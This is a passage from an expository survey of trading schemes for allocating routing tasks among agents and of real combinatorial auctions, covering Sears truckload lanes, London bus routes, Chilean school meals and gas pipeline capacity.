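Mixing types of trade helps because one trade can make another profitable. Suppose B holds the three cities on the line, and a local courier, who can't take on any other work, serves a fourth customer one mile up a side road from R for 1.50. Serving the fourth customer would add 2 to B's route or cost A 8, so no single-task trade lowers the total cost. After a cluster trade gives all three cities to A, A's route ends at R, and the fourth customer adds only 1. The courier can now profitably pass that customer to A, and the two trades together cut the total from 9.50 to 8. Andersson and Sandholm found this effect in their data, where the number of contracts of a given type did not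 always fall as trading went on.

### Trading without money

All these trades rely on payments, because without them no agent would take on a city that only lengthens its route. In *Cost of selfishness in the allocation of cities*, Moyaux and Marcon (2018) study salesmen who start from a shared depot with cities already assigned to them and want only to shorten their own routes. The salesmen can only swap one city for another, and only if neither route gets longer, so each keeps the same number of cities.

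Moyaux and Marcon compared four ways to arrange these exchanges. They also calculated the best plan that keeps each salesman's number of cities fixed, the best plan without that restriction, and the result with no trading. They used 130 maps for each problem size, with five or nine salesmen. For problems small enough to solve exactly, the table shows how much longer the median total route was than the best plan with fixed numbers of cities.

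| Arrangement | How cities change hands | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| Central grouping | A planner groups nearby cities and gives each salesman one group | about 5% |
| Contract net | One salesman offers a city to all the others and picks the best city in return | about 11% |
| Pairs | Two salesmen each propose a city to exchange | about 12% |
| Auction | Each salesman hands one city to an auctioneer, who redistributes them | about 20% |

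The auction avoids bundles. In each round, each salesman offers the city whose removal would shorten its route the most, skipping any it has already offered without success. Every salesman then bids the distance that each offered city would add to its route. The auctioneer gives each salesman one city so that the total distance is as short as possible and no route gets longer. With nine salesmen, each one bids on at most nine cities per round. Moyaux and Marcon considered exchanging several cities at a time, but noted that the number of possible exchanges would grow combinatorially.

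Finding the best plan with fixed numbers of cities took far longer than trading. With nine salesmen and 22 cities, the solver failed to finish at least one of the 130 maps within 24 hours. When it was stopped after 30 minutes on maps with more than about 45 cities, the plans it had reached were worse than those from all four kinds of trading.

With many cities and the 30-minute limit, the trading methods produced routes about 30 percent longer than the best unrestricted plan for five salesmen and about 60 percent longer for nine. Moyaux and Marcon use these figures as an upper estimate of how much selfishness lengthens routes, but the figures also include the extra distance caused by trading without money. On the line, if A starts with R, and B with P and Q, the agents can exchange R for P, which shortens both routes and reduces the total from 15 to 11. No further one-for-one exchange helps.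 If payments were allowed, B could pass Q and then R to A, reducing the total to 7, with both agents just as selfish.

### Salesmen who share a goal

Moyaux (2022), in *Organisations (de-)centralised to a greater or lesser degree for allocating cities*, repeated the comparison with salesmen who minimize the total distance. The salesmen no longer need to receive a city for every one they give up, as long as each keeps at least one city. The auction now allows bundles of one or two cities, and each salesman can win at most one bundle per round.

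With nine cities on offer, there are 45 bundles of one or two cities. Each salesman prices only 17 of them, the nine single cities and the eight pairs that include the city it offered. The auctioneer treats the other pairs as too expensive for that salesman, so a salesman can't take on two new cities in one round.

The table shows the median extra distance compared with a central solver for nine salesmen and 54 cities, with 30 minutes of computing time.

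| Arrangement | Extra distance |
|---|---|
| Auction with pairs | 25% |
| Exchanges between two salesmen | 35% |
| Contract net | 45% |
| Central grouping | 45% |
| No trading | 60% |

The auction went from last place to first among the trading methods. Moyaux suspects that bundles explain the change, since none of the versions for selfish salesmen used them. But the salesmen's goal changed at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

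Moyaux then fixed the problem at nine salesmen and 120 cities and reduced the computing time. The central solver found the shortest routes when it had more than 28 seconds, but with less than 7 seconds it did worse than every trading method and even worse than no trading. These time limits depend heavily on the software. To keep the comparison fair, Moyaux used the same general-purpose solver for every calculation, although specialized routing programs are much faster. The times also leave out the messages between salesmen, which would slow down trading in practice.

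### K-swaps for cooperative robots

*K-Swaps* (Zheng and Koenig) replaces the separate contract types with a single adjustable limit, K. In a K-swap, a group of agents makes at most K exchanges at once. In each exchange, one agent gives another a task and may get one back. With K = 1, this covers single-task trades and swaps. Higher values of K add cluster and multi-agent contracts. When K equals the number of tasks, one K-swap is always enough to reach the best allocation.

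The agents could send all their possible trades to a central planner, but each agent has many. If five agents hold four tasks each, an agent can make 1,506 different trades by giving up at most two of its tasks and taking on at most two others. If both limits are three, it can make 10,454.

Zheng and Koenig reduce the messages agents exchange by proving that every profitable trade includes at least one agent whose removal leaves only parts that are profitable on their own. Agents therefore only need to send each other the profitable parts, and the agent left out can complete the trade.

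On the line, with B holding all three cities and K = 3, B sends A its savings for the four sets of cities it would profit from giving away: 1 for P, 3 for P and Q, 1 for P and R, and 8 for all three. A sends nothing, because taking on cities only costs it money. A compares B's savings with its own costs of 4, 5, 7 and 7 and finds that only the trade of all three cities lowers the total cost. The theorem doesn't reduce the work of calculating routes, since A and B both still have to price every set.

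Robots can then make the most profitable trade, recalculate, and repeat until no profitable trades are left. A slower version simulates how trading would continue after each candidate trade and picks the one with the best final result. Zheng and Koenig tested these methods on office-like maps of 51 × 51 cells, starting from random allocations and from three kinds of successive auction, including one that sells two tasks per round. K-swaps significantly reduced the cost of several of these allocations, even with a small K.

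In these tests, the robots had just enough capacity for all the targets, so every robot was full. A robot could take on a target only if it also gave one up, which ruled out single-task and cluster trades. Andersson and Sandholm's advice to use only those two types therefore doesn't apply to full trucks.

### Private costs and holdouts

The guarantee for combined contracts assumes that agents accept any profitable trade. Self-interested agents may not, because they also care about the price. Suppose passing R to A saves B 5 and costs A 2, and they use TRACONET's rule of splitting the difference. If both are honest, the price is 3.50. If A claims that its cost is 4, the price rises to 4.50 and A earns an extra 1. B can gain in the same way by claiming that it will pay at most 3 instead of 5. But if both do this, A's bid of 4 is above B's limit of 3, so they don't trade, and the total cost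 stays at 10 instead of falling to 7.

VCG payments would make honesty the best strategy for both, but they wouldn't balance. A would receive 5, which is what the trade saves B, while B would pay only 2, which is A's cost. Someone else would have to provide the missing 3. An auctioneer that wants the work done may be willing to pay it, but two haulage companies trading with each other have no third party to cover it.

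Agents may also refuse a profitable trade because they expect a better one later. TRACONET's centers didn't look ahead this way, and neither did the agents in the experiments on contract types. Larger contracts give each participant more power to hold out. The three trucks in the ring save 12 only if all of them take part, so each can demand most of the saving.

K-swaps are even less suited to rival companies, because the agents send each other their true savings. Once A knows that B would save 8 by giving up all three cities, A can ask for a payment of 7.99 to take them.

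## Auctions of routes and services in practice

Companies have run auctions that accept bids on bundles since the early 1990s, and researchers have published records of some of them. These records are harder to interpret than simulations because the bidders' true costs are private, so a low price for a bundle may reflect a real saving or only a pricing tactic.

### Sears and its 854 lanes

In 1993, Sears's logistics subsidiary auctioned 854 lanes on which it was spending about $190 million a year. Until then, it had mostly negotiated with carriers one at a time. According to Ledyard and colleagues, it invited 14 carriers it had vetted to bid for three-year contracts. Each carrier could bid on any set of lanes, and Sears paid each winner its bid. The auction ran for five rounds, about a month apart. After each round, the auctioneer announced the provisional winners, whose bids carried over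 to the next round. The auction was to end when a round failed to lower the total cost by a set percentage.

| Round | Bids | Packages bid on | Packages in the winning plan | Yearly cost if the auction had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,383 | 2,374 | 650 | $187.1 million |
| 2 | 4,409 | 1,698 | 637 | $179.3 million |
| 3 | 4,595 | 2,273 | 577 | $172.7 million |
| 4 | 3,691 | 1,803 | 595 | $168.3 million |
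| 5 | 4,589 | 1,721 | 575 | $165.4 million |

The final cost was 13 percent below what Sears had been paying. The first round alone would have saved about $3 million. The other $22 million in savings came in later rounds, when carriers knew which bids were leading and could undercut them.

The number of possible bundles of 854 lanes has 258 digits, but the carriers sent at most 4,595 bids in a round, or about 330 per carrier. They submitted the bids as spreadsheets on floppy disks and did not complain that they could send too few. The software took 15 to 30 minutes to find the winners.

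About half of the bids combined lanes, but the winning packages were small. The final plan covered 854 lanes with 575 packages, so at most 279 packages can have contained more than one lane, and the rest were single lanes.

Nobody can tell how much of the 13 percent came from bundles, because the auction also replaced private negotiations with open competition and offered carriers longer contracts. Sears ran five more auctions in 1995 and 1996, with 17 to 190 lanes each, and estimated savings of between 7 and 25 percent. For lanes without an established price, it compared the bids with the backup rates that carriers quote for occasional loads, which probably made the savings look larger.

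### Truckload auctions after Sears

Caplice and Sheffi (2006), in *Combinatorial Auctions for Truckload Transportation*, estimate that more than a hundred companies ran several hundred such auctions between 1997 and 2003. The two managed several dozen of them, and the average shipper in those spent about $175 million a year on truckload transport. The cheapest combination of bids cut costs by 13 percent on average, the same percentage as at Sears.

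The shippers then gave up about half of that saving to get a plan that suited them better. Some wanted fewer carriers, and others guaranteed business to their existing carriers or insisted on faster delivery. A shipper typically had the software choose the winners several dozen times under different rules and compared the costs. As at Sears, carriers could bid on single lanes as well as bundles, and Caplice and Sheffi could not separate the effect of the bundles from the rest of the process.

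Most of these auctions had a single round of sealed bids, and winners received what they bid. Caplice and Sheffi had never seen a shipper use VCG payments. Sears had gained most of its savings from repeated rounds, but its carriers complained that the process took too long. Even a single-round auction usually takes three to six months.

### Why carriers price so few bundles

More than 80 percent of the carriers that take part in auctions receive at least one invitation a week, and almost half receive one every day. Analyzing each invitation takes more than a week of one person's work, and designing bundles takes additional time.

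Carriers also doubt that the freight in a bundle will materialize. Winning a lane gives a carrier the right to haul any loads on it, but contracts rarely promise a volume. A carrier that offers a low price for the loop from A to B to C and back may haul a load from A to B and find nothing waiting at B. Even if there is a load, the shipper may give it to another truck already unloading there, because that truck's carrier will often take 5 to 8 percent off its rate to avoid driving away empty. Carriers therefore discount a bundle by less than they would if the loads were certain, and tend to include only busy lanes.

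The way carriers price single lanes also leaves less for bundles to add. Caplice and Sheffi give the lowest price a carrier should accept for a lane as

price = direct cost + value of a truck at the origin − value of a truck at the destination,

where a truck's value in a region is what it can expect to earn on its next load from there. Suppose that driving between Chicago and Miami costs $1,000 in either direction, and that a truck is worth $300 in Chicago but only $50 in Miami. The lane to Miami is then priced at $1,250 and the lane back at $750. Together they come to $2,000, exactly the direct cost of the round trip. The single prices already include the average benefit of a return load, so a bundle of the two lanes is worth a further discount only if it makes the return load more certain.

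The shipper cannot easily suggest good bundles, because the best ones depend on the carrier's other customers. In one of Caplice and Sheffi's examples, a carrier already has plenty of loads from Detroit to Philadelphia and from New York to Boston. It can offer a better rate from Boston to Detroit if it also wins the lane from Philadelphia to New York, because the four lanes then form a loop. The obvious bundle, Boston to Detroit and back, might raise its costs, because it already has more loads leaving Detroit than trucks arriving there.

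Caplice, who wrote a doctoral thesis on bidding for combinations of lanes, later argued in SCDigest's *MIT's Chris Caplice on the Myth of Combinatorial Freight Bids* (2015) that the idea works on paper but is impractical to implement, although some shippers still try it.

### London bus routes

London has auctioned contracts to run its bus routes since 1985, and operators may bid on combinations of routes. Cantillon and Pesendorfer (2004), in *Auctioning Bus Routes*, collected the bids from 179 auctions held between December 1995 and May 2001, which covered 674 routes. An auction usually included a few routes from the same part of the city, with an average of 3.8 and a maximum of 21. The transport authority took sealed bids from approved operators, picked the cheapest combination, with small exceptions for quality, and paid the winners what they bid. Finding the winners was easy because each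 auction had so few routes.

Operators could submit as many bids as they liked, on bundles of any size. The rules amounted to OR bids, so an operator could not express negative synergy.

Even in these small auctions, operators left most bundles without a price of their own:

| Routes in the auction | Possible bundles | Bids per operator | Discounted bundles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
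| 3 | 7 | 2.42 | 0.41 |
| 4 to 6 | 15 to 63 | 3.18 | 0.84 |
| 7 to 9 | 127 to 511 | 5.06 | 1.45 |

With two routes, 18 percent of the operators that took part priced both routes and offered a discount on the pair. With three routes, only 3 percent priced every bundle, and with four, none did. Two routes make only three bundles, which take little work to price, so the effort of preparing bids cannot fully explain the low share even there. Another reason is that many operators had no discount to offer.

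When operators offered a discount, it averaged 4.9 percent for two routes, 6.1 percent for three and 7.7 percent for four. These figures look small partly because the routes differ in size. Measured against the price of the smallest route in the bundle, the average discount was 28 percent. Operators attributed their discounts to sharing spare buses and garage costs between routes, and to more efficient work schedules. But they were no more likely to offer a discount when the routes used the same type of bus.

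### Discounts without savings

A bidder may discount a bundle even if doing the work together saves nothing. Suppose an operator can run each of two routes for 5, or both for 10. It has one rival on each route, and knows that one will ask 7 and the other 15, but not which. If it bids just under 15 on each route, it wins only the route where its rival asks 15, for a profit of just under 10. If it bids just under 22 for the pair, it always beats the rivals' combined price, for a profit of just under 12.

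The operator also has to keep its single-route bids high. If it bid 14 on each route, the authority could accept one of those bids and a rival's bid of 7 on the other route, for a total of 21. The operator would then lose the bundle and earn 9 instead of 12, so its best choice is to ask at least 15 for either route alone. An outsider would see single bids adding up to 30 or more and a bundle bid of 22, which looks like a large synergy.

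Bundle discounts can lead an auction to choose a plan that isn't the cheapest. Suppose a large operator can run each of two routes for 80 and bids 100 for either or 180 for both. A local operator with costs of 70 bids 85 for the first route, and another with costs of 90 bids 97 for the second. The local bids total 182, so the large operator wins both routes with its bundle, and the work costs 160. The cheapest plan would give the first route to the local operator and the second to the large one, for 150. The first local operator loses a route it can run at the lowest cost because the bids on the other route were too high.

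*Combination Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Cantillon and Pesendorfer, 2006) shows that allowing bids on a pair of routes makes the allocation less efficient when a large bidder faces local rivals whose costs are unrelated and no bidder has a built-in advantage on either route. Separate auctions would give each route to the operator with the lowest cost under these conditions. Allowing bids on the pair can also raise what the buyer pays. But if the synergies between the routes are large enough, it improves efficiency and lowers what the buyer pays. The buyer therefore needs to know the bidders' costs to decide whether to allow bundles.

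### Working back from bids to costs

Cantillon and Pesendorfer estimate those costs from the bids. They assume that each operator knows how likely any bid is to win and chooses the most profitable one. An earlier example shows the calculation for a single item. A expected B to ask anything from 7 to 11, and A's best bid was 9. An observer who sees the bid of 9 can work out that it wins with probability 1/2, and that asking 1 more would lower that probability by 1/4. The bid is the best choice only if A's profit margin is 1/2 ÷ 1/4 = 2, so A's cost must be 7.

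With two routes, an operator has three costs, one for each route and one for the pair. If it makes three separate bids, each bid gives an equation, and the three equations determine the costs. Cantillon and Pesendorfer estimate the chances of winning from all operators' bids, and they account for the way an operator's single-route bids compete with its own bid for the pair. If an operator offers no discount on the pair, the method gives only an upper limit on its synergy, the saving from running both routes, because an operator with a larger saving would have offered a discount.

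They applied the method to 118 auctions of up to three routes. In the two-route auctions, the estimated synergy was positive in only 24 of 57 cases, and the median was −11 percent, meaning that running both routes typically cost at least 11 percent more than the sum of their separate costs. In the three-route auctions, synergy was positive in 15 of 46 cases, with a median of −24 percent. Cantillon and Pesendorfer suggest that the reason is limited garage space. A typical garage holds 50 to 100 buses, and extra routes become expensive to run as it fills up. In a later study of London's buses, Marra and Oswald also find that garages matter, since routes are not always run from the nearest one and buses must drive empty to their starting points.

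The authority's choices may have been costly. In 20 of the 36 two-route auctions, another allocation would have been cheaper, and the median loss was 7.8 percent of the authority's own cost estimate. In 13 of those 20, a bundle won although splitting the routes between operators would have been cheaper. These losses are lower limits, because the comparison leaves out losing bidders whose costs the method could not determine.

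However, the size of these synergies is uncertain because the estimates rest on many assumptions. Most operators did not submit enough bids to reveal all their costs, and in two-route auctions only 4 of 210 observations had enough bids to do so. Cantillon and Pesendorfer also had to guess the secret maximum prices above which the authority would reject a bid. When they narrowed the range of these prices, the median synergy kept the same sign but changed to −30 percent for two routes and −13 percent for three.

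OR bids have another drawback when synergies are negative, because an operator with garage space for only one more route may win two. Cantillon and Pesendorfer list XOR bids and separate auctions as alternatives worth testing.

### School meals in Chile

Chile's government has bought school meals through a combinatorial auction since 1997. It divides the country into territorial units and auctions some of them each year in a single sealed round, in which firms may bid on bundles of up to eight units. A computer picks the winners by solving an integer program. Epstein, Henríquez and colleagues, who designed the auction, estimated in *A Combinatorial Auction Improves School Meals in Chile* (2002) that it saved about $40 million a year. That figure covers the whole new system, so it does not isolate the effect of bundles.

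Each bidder here prices hundreds or even thousands of bundles, far more than London's bus operators do, but thirty units can form about 8.7 million bundles of up to eight units.

There are too many bids to estimate a separate profit margin for each one. Kim, Olivares and Weintraub (2014), in *Measuring the Performance of Large-Scale Combinatorial Auctions*, therefore assume that a firm sets its margins according to a few features of the bundle, such as its size. They then infer costs from the bids, much as in the London study.

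Estimates for Chile's meal auction put the savings from synergies at about 5 percent of costs and firms' margins at about 5 percent as well. The allocation is about 98 percent efficient, so the bundles mostly reflect real savings. A meal supplier that wins several neighboring units can buy food in larger quantities and share deliveries, while a bus operator that wins more routes may run out of garage space. Firms can offer tactical discounts in both auctions, but these do less damage where bundles really are cheaper to supply.

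### Carriers that pool their orders

Carriers can also use combinatorial auctions to exchange orders among themselves. Gansterer and Hartl describe the usual procedure in the survey *Collaborative vehicle routing*. Each carrier puts the orders it least wants to serve into a common pool. An auctioneer groups the pooled orders into bundles, the carriers bid on them, the auctioneer picks the winners, and the carriers share the profit. Even a modest pool has too many possible bundles to offer them all, so the auctioneer usually offers a selection, chosen without knowing the carriers' costs.

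The evidence for these auctions comes from simulations, including the studies by Los and colleagues and by Sandholm, which used real orders but simulated the trading. *The Decentralized Field Service Routing Problem* (Avraham, Raviv and Khmelnitsky, 2017) studies a related case, in which a company hires contractors to visit its customers for repairs and other services. The contractors already have jobs from other clients and won't reveal them, so the company usually divides the work by area.

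Avraham and colleagues instead have the company allocate the tasks through a series of combinatorial auctions with VCG payments, and then let the contractors exchange tasks anonymously. In their simulations, the total cost was close to that of a planner who knew every contractor's jobs, and considerably lower than under a simple rule of thumb. But the simulated contractors calculated their costs exactly and bid honestly, while the carriers in Caplice and Sheffi's auctions struggled to find the time to bid.

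### Bidding on endpoints instead of routes

*Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks* (Csáji and Csercsik, October 2026) proposes an auction in which bidders would not have to list routes. It deals mainly with natural gas pipelines. European operators currently sell pipeline capacity in simultaneous auctions with rising prices, although a buyer needs capacity on every pipe between its supplier and its customers. In an earlier design by Csercsik, buyers bid on whole routes, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network. A network of ten stages with two parallel pipes in each has 1,024 routes.

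In the new design, a buyer names only the places where gas can enter the network, the place where the buyer needs it, and the amounts and values. For example, a buyer can ask for up to 2 units from A or up to 3 from B, but no more than 4 in total. The auctioneer then finds the routes. Because gas can be divided into any amounts, the problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

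Csáji and Csercsik prove that the result is never worse than when buyers bid on listed routes, and is the same if they list every possible route. Any gain therefore comes entirely from routes buyers would have left out.

They also study payments. If every buyer can use every source at the same price and does not care where its gas comes from, VCG payments are also core-selecting. This can fail when buyers are tied to particular suppliers. Suppose a pipe that can carry 1 unit joins a western and an eastern town, with a gas source near each. Each town wants 2 units, worth 10 apiece, but has a contract only with the source at the other end. If both buy, the opposite flows cancel out and each town gets its 2 units, for a total value of 40. One town alone could get only 1 unit, worth 10. Each VCG payment is then 10 − (40 − 20) = −10, so the auctioneer would have to pay each town 10 to take the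 gas.

For such cases, Csáji and Csercsik propose prices based on the value of one more unit of capacity on each pipe. In the example, the pipe is not full, so both towns pay nothing for capacity. These prices are always core-selecting, but honest bidding is no longer always best. A buyer may gain by asking for less gas, so that a pipe stays just short of full and its price falls to zero.

The evidence consists of proofs and small examples, with no data from an actual auction. The approach also requires the auctioneer to know the network and the cost of using each pipe. A shipper knows the roads but not where a carrier's trucks will be or what other loads they will have, so it could not plan the carrier's routes in the same way.
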